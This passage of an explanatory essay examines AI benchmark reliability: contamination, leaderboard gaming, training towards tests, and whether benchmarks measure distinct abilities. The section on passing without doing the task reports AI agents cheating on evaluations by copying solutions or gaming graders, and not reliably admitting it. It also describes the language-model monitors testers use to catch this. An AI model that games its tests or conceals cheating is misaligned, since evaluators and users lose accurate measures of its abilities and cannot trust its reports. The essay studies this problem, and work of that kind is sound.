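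*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple, where most of the original team worked, hadn't released these questions, so Opus wrote new ones. The scores fell almost exactly as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the added details were truly irrelevant and approved only 117 of 945. One rejected detail was that three of a basketball player's baskets were later confirmed to be worth two points instead of three, which a solver could reasonably take into account. On the approved questions, scores fell by 0 to 2 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

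GPT-4o also stopped failing, so better models can't be the main explanation. Most of the drop seems to come from ambiguous questions, since the large drop disappeared with either reviewer's selection. But the second AI reviewer approved 36% of the questions and the first only 12%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous is uncertain. A sample of 117 is also too small to rule out a drop of a few points.

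### Contamination in newer models

These results suggest that recent leading models can do grade-school arithmetic on problems they haven't seen. But the same generation of models could recite parts of SWE-bench Verified, so contamination hasn't gone away. Outsiders can rarely measure how much of a benchmark is in a leading model's training data, so the most detailed evidence comes from smaller open models.

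Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training and a 1% sample of the earlier data. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Olmo's developers have since fixed this. They also found semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem and 76% of the CodeForces problems.

The CodeForces figure is less reliable. Language models classified pairs as duplicates or not, and one duplicate among its 100 closest matches was enough to count a problem as contaminated. Wrongly flagging one pair in 200 would alone make about 39% of clean problems look contaminated. The MBPP figure is more reliable because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates.

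To estimate the effect on scores, the team trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 10,000 examples each, with or without 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR questions. The duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points on the MuSR questions that had not been duplicated. The team made four duplicates per question, based on the rate it had found for MBPP, but it duplicated half the benchmark at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the contaminated training set. The team's search had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, so the gain is better read as a possible effect of contamination than a typical one.

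### Correcting a score for memorized answers

Suppose a model knows a share *c* of the answers by heart and has a true success rate *a* on the rest. Its score is then

*s* = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*,

so its true success rate is

*a* = (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

For a model that scores 80%, the formula gives:

| Share known by heart | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 75% |
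| 40% | 66.7% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 0% |

A little memorization therefore hardly matters in this case. The formula can also estimate how much a model has memorized. If a model scores 80% on an old test and 72% on an equally hard new one, it may have memorized about 29% of the old answers (0.08/0.28).

Memorization is much harder to detect in strong models, because it can raise their scores only slightly. A model that solves 97% of new problems and has memorized a third of the old ones would score 98% on the old test. The leading models' small drops on GSM1k are therefore good evidence that they could do the arithmetic, but not that their training data was clean.

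The formula assumes that the memorized items are as hard as the others, but Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data. If a model would have solved the memorized problems anyway, the formula subtracts too much. It can also subtract too little, because training on some questions can raise scores on the rest, as it did in the MuSR experiment. In that case *a* is the success rate on unseen questions from the same benchmark, which may be higher than the success rate on other tests of the same ability.

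### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is a held-out set. Its makers have to run every test themselves, and they may still have to send the questions to the company whose model they are testing. Zhang and colleagues thought companies were unlikely to train on questions received this way, but they kept some problems in reserve in case their test set, GSM1k, leaked. The ARC Prize Foundation adds that a private set should differ in kind from the public examples, because otherwise developers can train on similar public questions.

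Another approach is to write new questions for every round, as the research mathematics test First Proof (2026) does. In October 2026, five AI systems each had 24 hours to solve ten problems. Thirty experts then met for two days to grade the answers, and the organisers published the problems, solutions and referee reports a few days later. This takes a lot of expert work, and a score based on ten questions is imprecise. The best system solved nine, and the Wilson interval around 90% runs from about 60% to 98%. The same system had solved seven in the previous round, but the problems were different, so some of the gain may come from an easier set.

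Benchmark makers can also encrypt their files or protect them with a password, as OpenAI recommends. This takes little effort and keeps web crawlers from collecting the questions. But it doesn't stop a developer who wants to train on them, and one person can undo the protection by posting an unprotected copy.

Generated items, like those in GSM-Symbolic, take almost no work to produce once someone has written the templates. But Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers in old problems covers only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A developer can also use the same templates, or imitate them, to produce endless training data.

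Unsolved problems have no answer key to leak. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other models solved none. A test this hard can't distinguish between most models, and a problem can't be reused once it has been solved. Adamczewski and Bloom also accept that parts of a solution may already be in the literature.

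### Secrecy and outside checking: the FrontierMath dispute

Keeping a test secret protects it from contamination, but it also stops outsiders from checking the questions or finding out who has seen them. Both difficulties apply to FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original maths problems that can take a specialist hours or days.

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems private. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25%, compared with a previous best of 2%, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*. The same day, Epoch AI's paper acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the funding. They had been forbidden even to email about the problems, and according to the post,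 most had probably assumed that no AI company would see the answers.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions, except for an unfinished set of 50 problems, for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. Epoch AI had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement.

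In a reply to the LessWrong post, an Epoch AI employee wrote that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Several commenters doubted that outsiders could check this. Others objected that access helps even without training, because a company can test many experimental models on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed OpenAI's reporting was accurate but couldn't vouch for it before a test on the held-out problems.

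BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI later tested it. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between that score and OpenAI's, since the two tests used 180 and 290 problems and the standard error of the difference is under four points. But OpenAI may have used a better harness, more computing power or an easier selection of problems, and its December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. The gap therefore doesn't establish that OpenAI misused its access, and people who can't see the problems can't settle the question.

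Secrecy also made errors harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of FrontierMath's 350 problems and removed 12 more, 42% in total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. By contrast, an independent programmer could publish an audit of SWE-bench Pro the day after OpenAI recommended it, because anyone could download the tasks. Because the tasks are public, they can also end up in training data.

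A delay can provide some of both benefits. First Proof publishes everything after each round. Zhang and colleagues promised to release GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. A delay doesn't solve the problem of unequal access, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes a newer collection of unsolved problems. Epoch AI charges for the programs that check solutions to these problems and promises to offer them to everyone on the same terms. Developers who pay can still use the programs to improve their models, but none gets an exclusive advantage.

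## Gaming: when scores are raised without raising the ability

*Gaming* a benchmark means raising a score by more than the model's ability justifies. A developer can do this even without having seen the benchmark's questions. The model itself can also do it, and in either case there may be no intent to deceive.

Suppose a model's GSM8K score rises from 80% to 84%. If its developer taught it to check its arithmetic, and it now makes fewer mistakes on other problems too, that is honest optimisation. If the test problems accidentally ended up in its training data, that is contamination. If the developer ran the same test again and got a better result by chance, that is luck. But if the developer runs the test ten times and publishes only the best result, that is gaming, because scores chosen this way are too high on average. These categories can overlap. For example, a developer that deliberately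 trains a model on the test answers is both contaminating and gaming.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it to control something. A popular version goes further: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) cite both in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of the best-known public ranking of chatbots.

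With benchmarks, the regularity is that models with higher scores tend to have more of the ability. Once developers compete on the score, they have a reason to raise it in the easiest way, which may not be to improve the ability. But Goodhart wrote only that the regularity will *tend* to collapse. GSM8K was a target for years, and the leading models still did about as well on the new problems in GSM1k. A score can remain a good measure if doing the task well is the easiest way to raise it. The main easier alternatives are publishing only favourable results, training towards the test, and satisfying the grader without doing the task.

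### Choosing what to report

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that opened in 2023, has no answer key. Visitors type any prompt they like, read replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns these votes into scores. It gives each model *i* a strength π<sub>i</sub> and assumes that *i* beats *j* with probability

π<sub>i</sub>/(π<sub>i</sub> + π<sub>j</sub>).

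A win over a strong opponent therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one. The published scores work like chess ratings, so a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes, and a 20-point lead about 53%.

Singh and colleagues combined data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers. They found that the Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March, and academic labs had none. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, a rival developer, and began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer votes than comparable models.)

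To see how much private testing can help, suppose all 27 versions are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A single version has only a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 2σ too high, but the chance that at least one of 27 does so is 1 − 0.9772<sup>27</sup>, or about 46%. The highest of *n* scores will on average exceed the true score by σ times

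∫ *x* *n* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*x*,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability of a value below *x*. For 27 versions, the integral is 2.0.

In their own experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a 95% range of about ±21 points, so σ was about 10.7 points.

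| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best score | In points, if σ = 10.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 16 |
| 27 | 2.00σ | 21 |
| 50 | 2.25σ | 24 |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the gap between the identical copies was within the margin of error. It was, but picking the best of several versions exploits that error.

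The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to what chance alone would produce. With 3,000 votes between well-matched models, the standard deviation of a score is about 6 points, or less if there are many ties, so the best of 50 equal versions should score at most 14 points too high. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions would need a standard deviation of 65 points, far more than measurement error produces, so most of that gain would have to come from real differences between the versions.

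If the versions a developer tests really differ, testing can find a better one, and LMArena defends private testing on this ground. Suppose the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and σ is still 10.7. The best of 27 will then appear about 45 points better than average. About 10 of those points are luck. The other 35 are real, but only in the sense that the version is better at winning votes on the Arena. The inflation is smaller than for identical versions, but a rival that submits only one version misses out on the whole 45 points.

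The advantage from luck also shrinks as new votes come in. If each of 27 equal versions had 1,000 votes before release, the winner's 21-point excess should fall to about 7 points after 2,000 more votes and to about 2 points after 9,000 more. LMArena promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. But a developer can still quote the inflated score on release day, before new votes lower it.

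LMArena denied favouring anyone, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. That answers the charge of secrecy better than the statistical objection, which is that reporting the best of many results inflates a score even if everyone has equal access. The objection also applies to other benchmarks. For example, a developer that tries 27 prompts on GPQA Diamond and reports the best result will get a similar boost.

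### Training towards the test

Developers whose models take part in the Arena also receive some of the prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data. This data can help a developer prepare for future votes, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

To measure the benefit of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from the Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts where a language model judges the answers. The win rate against a model of similar size rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. Scores on the MMLU exam hardly changed, which they took as a sign that the gain was specific to the Arena.

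LMArena objected that ArenaHard involves no human votes. ArenaHard's rankings usually match the Arena's closely, but Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that they still would after this kind of training. MMLU is also a poor check on whether the gain carried over, because practice at answering open-ended questions might make a model better at other open-ended questions without teaching it the facts that a multiple-choice exam tests.

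Training can also prepare a model for the form of a test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 models from before and after November 2023. Newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older models trained with the same amount of computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, which could easily be chance.

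Another experiment suggests that the MMLU gap came from the test's format rather than from memorised questions. ARC Challenge (a school science test unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (a common-sense test) normally check which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the text. Newer models had no clear lead on either test in this form. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models led by a large margin.

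They don't regard such training as malpractice, and the GSM8K result shows why calling it gaming is hard. Working through 600,000 maths problems teaches more than a format. Older models that catch up after that much practice may still have been worse at maths before it. The result weakens the claim that newer models learn more efficiently, but not the claim that they solve more problems as released.

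Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave models much less help. Each model got one question with its answer, then practised on the benchmark's questions without an answer key, earning a reward when its answer matched the one it gave most often. Before this preparation, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with special training in reasoning beat the original model by an average of 27 points on maths tests, but afterwards the gap almost disappeared. Since the original model had seen only one correct answer, it must already have been able to solve many of the problems it had been failing.

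One group of models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. These models were trained on the output of a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel think such training can produce real gains in reasoning. But Wang and Heckel's own method may teach more than the format, because it also trains a model to give its most common answer more consistently. Their main experiments also used small models from a single family.

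Unequal preparation can change which model looks best. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after training each model on practice questions for the benchmark. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average before the training and about 88% after it. Even the two maths benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55 before the training, and 0.84 after it.

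Zhang (2026) explains in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that ordinary scores suit someone who will use a model as it is, while scores after equal preparation suit someone who will train it further. The bakery just wants to process its orders, so it should use the ordinary scores. Equal preparation is also expensive, and outsiders can't freely apply it to models that developers keep private.

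Choosing training data to match a benchmark is a borderline case of gaming. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes scoring documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeping the top 10%. As with coaching, whether this is gaming depends on whether the model also improves on benchmarks that weren't used to choose the data.

### Passing without doing the task

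Many newer benchmarks test *agents*, which are models that can use tools such as a web browser or run programs. An agent with enough freedom can sometimes get a passing mark without doing the work. In mid-June 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied the solution from a project's history instead of working it out, according to The Decoder. (OpenAI's finding that many of the tasks were faulty came later.)

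When DeepSWE replaced the earlier test, OpenAI's coding agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's agent with Claude Opus 4.8, which had 73. This doesn't prove that the Claude agent had copied solutions, because the two tests also contain different tasks. The index has since changed again, and the version in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* includes neither DeepSWE nor the test it replaced.

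Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how testers have implemented it. They distinguish *solution contamination*, in which the model gets improper access to the answer during the test, from *grader gaming*, in which it exploits a weakness in the scoring. By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking an explicit rule or knowing it has done anything wrong. According to CAISI's *Background*, validity depends on whether the solution defeats the evaluator's purpose. A loophole also penalises models that follow the spirit of the instructions, since they attempt the task as intended and may fail.

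Two audits looked at how much cheating is possible. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* (2026), an automated system found ways to get nearly perfect scores on most of 10 popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), models instructed to look for shortcuts found them in 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). A language model judged which passing attempts were cheating. People checked the first 49 of those 409 tasks and found no mistakes, which would be unlikely if the judge's true error rate were above about 6%.

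Models cheat much less often when nobody has told them to. Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past test records and found that models had solved tasks by cheating in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity tasks had attempted it, at rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's rates don't contradict CAISI's lower figures, because they count attempts rather than successes.

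It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear link and thinks the details of training matter more. In a study cited by CAISI, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic gave models deliberately impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating, and found that more capable models generally cheated more. Both findings could be right if more capable models cheat mainly when they cannot succeed honestly.

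Even occasional cheating can ruin a measurement if it happens on the tasks that matter most. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tried to measure the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. R&D World reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours.

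Counting the attempts as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and leaving them out removes much of the evidence about long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measure of what the model could do.

### Defences

The simplest defence against selective reporting is to publish every result. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish the results of private versions too, and to limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. With three equally good versions, the best score is on average 0.85σ too high, compared with 2.0σ for 27. But a developer could still test nine batches of three and report the best score, which would inflate it as much as testing 27 at once. If the Arena published how many versions each developer tested, readers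 could at least estimate the inflation.

Limits on submissions also make it harder to tune a model to a secret test by trial and error, as critics feared OpenAI could do with FrontierMath. Such tuning works even if the developer never sees a question, and searching the training data for test questions can't detect it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) distinguishes this leakage through the evaluator from leakage through the training data.

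Independent testers run every model under the same conditions. When the Center for AI Safety ran SWE-bench Pro, it removed the project histories that models could exploit and blocked access to GitHub, though it warns that stronger models may find other loopholes. Outside testers may still depend on the developer. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its written reasoning before release, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report.

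Testers can also read the *transcript*, the record of what the model wrote and did during the test. Because transcripts are long and cheating is rare, CAISI uses several language models to flag suspicious runs. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, these models did better when given the intended solution and examples of what counts as cheating. Public transcripts also let outsiders check old results. After people discovered a loophole in SWE-bench Verified, they could use past transcripts to see how it had affected the leaderboard. Asking the model whether it cheated is less useful. AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning.

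Test rules can also be too strict. On one cybersecurity benchmark, CAISI had told models not to look up any additional information, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code and inspect it. The new rules allow this but forbid looking up ready-made attacks. Keeping the old rule might have made the test understate what models could do in realistic conditions.

Benchmark makers can also remove loopholes before anyone uses the test. The automated system in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game* helped reduce the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks. These figures include only the weaknesses the system could find, so testers still need to read transcripts from each new model.

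### The case for competition

AI researchers have competed on shared tests since the late 1980s, as Kearns notes, and there is good evidence that such competition can improve the technology as well as the scores. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt cite several studies of image recognition in which the exact scores were unreliable but the rankings mostly stayed the same. Models that did better on ImageNet usually did better on other image tests too, even though researchers had spent years trying to raise their ImageNet scores.

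The evidence for language models is more mixed, since the benchmarks disagreed much more before the models had equal preparation. But in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, models trained with more computing power still scored higher after all the models had been prepared for the test. Familiarity with the test explained why newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same computing power, but it didn't explain why larger training runs led to higher scores.

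Trying 27 ideas and keeping the best is also common in ordinary research. The winning idea's score will usually be somewhat too high and should fall on a fresh set of questions. But if the ideas differed in quality, the winner is still likely to be better than a typical one of the other 26.

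## Whether tests of different abilities measure different things

Suppose the bakery's owner wants a model that reasons well, because orders are complicated, and doesn't care whether it knows any history. She finds that the same models score highest on a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Those models may be good at both reasoning and recalling facts, but the two benchmarks may instead measure the same ability, or both may reward something else, such as skill at multiple-choice questions.

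### Separating the ability from the format

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait, which the tester wants to measure, and a method of measuring it. Either can affect the scores. To separate their effects, a researcher measures at least two traits with at least two methods and correlates every test with every other. The resulting table is called a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

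Here are four correlations from such a matrix, all for a multiple-choice reasoning test, in three invented cases:

| Compared with | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same test, repeated | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| A written reasoning test | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| A multiple-choice knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| A written knowledge test | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

In case A, the test agrees best with the other reasoning test despite the different format, as it should if it measures reasoning. In case B, it agrees best with the other multiple-choice test, so its scores depend more on the format than on reasoning. In case C, the two reasoning tests agree well, but they agree just as well with the knowledge tests. Nothing in case C suggests that reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, so the 0.80 between the reasoning tests does not by itself validate them.

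For discriminant validity, Campbell and Fiske require two tests of the same trait to agree more closely than tests of different traits, even when the latter share a method. They also want the traits to relate to one another in the same way whatever the method.

Many psychological tests failed these checks. In a 1934 study, classmates' ratings of pupils' courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. In a 1936 study, three parts of a social intelligence test correlated 0.23 to 0.31 with one another and 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of general mental alertness. These correlations provided no evidence that social intelligence was a separate ability.

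### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

AI benchmarks rarely test each ability in every format, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the method in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, of which 17 test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 test safety properties such as social bias and refusal of harmful requests. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept their makers said they measured. They then used the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings rather than scores, to check how similarly each pair of benchmarks ordered the models.

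The researchers left out eight benchmarks because their rankings were unreliable. Four were saturated, and on the other four, scores depended too much on whether models put their answers in the expected format. In one of these, bAbI, the instructions were to reply with a single word, but 52 questions required a two-step route such as "west north". 47 of the models scored zero on those questions.

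Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with knowledge tests as with one another. Summarisation tests were distinct from the rest, but across all the other capability concepts, the average correlation between benchmarks was the same to two decimal places whether or not they shared a concept. The result was almost the same for models released before October 2024 and for newer ones.

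The researchers also tried to predict individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they held back a fifth of the answers and predicted them both with one ability score per model and with a separate score for each benchmark. They measured how often a correct answer got a higher predicted chance of being correct than a wrong one. Using separate scores for a reasoning and a knowledge benchmark improved this by only 1.1 percentage points on average. For two reasoning benchmarks, the improvement was 1.6 points.

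Part of the problem is that the knowledge group includes medical exam questions that also take reasoning, and the reasoning group includes legal questions that also take knowledge. The models also differed widely in strength, with the open ones ranging from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. As Desai and colleagues acknowledge, they didn't remove this overall difference before comparing concepts, and it could hide smaller differences between reasoning and knowledge.

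Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks were the clearest exception. Models gain points on refusal benchmarks for turning down harmful requests and lose points on over-refusal benchmarks for turning down harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42, so the method can find differences between benchmarks. But a single tendency to refuse everything would also produce a negative correlation, so the two kinds of benchmark may partly measure the same caution, scored in opposite directions.

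### The effect of format, and a bias test that tracks reasoning

Desai and colleagues tested whether format matters more than concept in the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They estimated how much the agreement between two benchmarks increases when both test the same concept, and when both use the same format: multiple choice, a short answer that must match the key, or a longer answer that another model judges. A shared format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138.

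In that comparison, nearly all the refusal benchmarks used a judge model and none of the reasoning benchmarks did, so some of the apparent effect of format could come from the difference between refusing and reasoning. Better evidence comes from the one multiple-choice refusal benchmark, which ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like other refusal tests. It's only one benchmark, but it shares its format with one group of tests and its concept with another, as Campbell and Fiske's method requires.

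Several of the bias benchmarks give separate scores for gender and race, which allows a similar comparison. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, two benchmarks' gender scores should correlate more strongly than one benchmark's gender and race scores. Instead, the average correlation was 0.72 higher within a benchmark than between benchmarks that tested bias against the same group.

One popular bias benchmark, BBQ, seems to measure reasoning more than bias. One of its questions says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might an unbiased model that reasons poorly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% range 0.07 to 0.23). The other bias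 benchmarks often give conflicting results, so BBQ's correlation with them is easy to exceed. Still, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in a developer's release report, and it could rise just because the new model reasons better.

### The general factor

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence explained this. Language models show a similar pattern. A *general factor* is a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences in models' scores across many benchmarks.

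A common way to look for one is *principal component analysis*, which works like this:

1. Make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that no benchmark dominates just because its scores are more spread out.
3. Give each benchmark a weight and add up each model's weighted scores. Choose the weights that spread the models' totals as widely as possible, keeping the sum of the squared weights at 1. These totals are the first component.
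4. Find the weights that give the widest spread among totals that don't correlate with the first component. These are the second component, and so on.
5. Work out what share of the total variance each component accounts for.

If every pair of *k* benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, the first component's share is

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

If ten benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.7, their first principal component accounts for 73% of the variance. This percentage is calculated from the correlations alone, so it adds no evidence about what causes them. It also depends on the number of benchmarks, and would be 78% for four benchmarks with the same correlations.

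*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related method to 156 models and 10 benchmarks, and found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, says the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60% in human tests. Krakauer also distinguishes the statistical pattern, which researchers have repeatedly found in people, from the theory that one mental capacity causes it. Some psychologists accept the pattern but reject the theory, arguing, for example, that any two tests draw on overlapping sets of many small skills.

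Tests of different abilities may still measure partly different things. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. If abilities are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.79 will put about 80% of pairs of models in the same order, and two with a correlation of 0.68 about 75%. So a coding benchmark is a slightly better guide than a maths benchmark to which of two models is better at coding, but the maths benchmark is still far better than chance.

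### Combining benchmarks into one scale

If one dimension covers most of the differences, a single number can summarise a model fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is such a number. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks, even though no model has taken them all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which predicts model *m*'s score on benchmark *b* as

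σ(α<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>).

*C*<sub>m</sub> is the model's capability and *D*<sub>b</sub> is the benchmark's difficulty. When they are equal, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α<sub>b</sub> determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Models that have taken several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have taken different ones. Suppose an old test and a new test both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 88% on the old test and 12% on the new one, so its capability is 2 units above the old test's difficulty and 2 units below the new test's. Model B has taken only the new test and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. B is therefore 2 units ahead of A and should score about 98% on the old test.

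No set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces real scores exactly, so a program looks for the set whose predicted scores are closest to the actual ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It scores only models with results from at least four benchmarks.

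The index is useful for prediction. In Ho and colleagues' data, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. The choice of benchmarks also barely affects it. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared it with an index built from a different set of benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

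None of this shows that models have a single ability, because the formula assumes one. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, it would count about twice as much without adding any new information about the models. A specialised model can also get a low score despite excelling at its speciality.

### A second dimension: "Claudiness"

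In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the data behind the index. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights for every benchmark listed. The second had positive weights for tests of computer use and office tasks, and negative weights for tests of video understanding and very hard maths. The five models with the highest scores on the second component were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

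Burnham describes this component as borderline significant. The analysis also estimated missing scores from those of the five most similar models, which could exaggerate patterns already in the data. But the profile fits Anthropic's reputation for concentrating on coding agents, and Ho and colleagues found something similar with a different method. Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

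The second dimension hardly matters if the bakery is choosing between a three-year-old model and a new one, since the new one will probably be better at everything. It matters more if the bakery is choosing between two leading models released in the same month, because their overall scores may be almost equal.

### Does size or age explain the pattern?

Scores on different benchmarks might rise together because some models are bigger or newer than others. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren because both increase with age.

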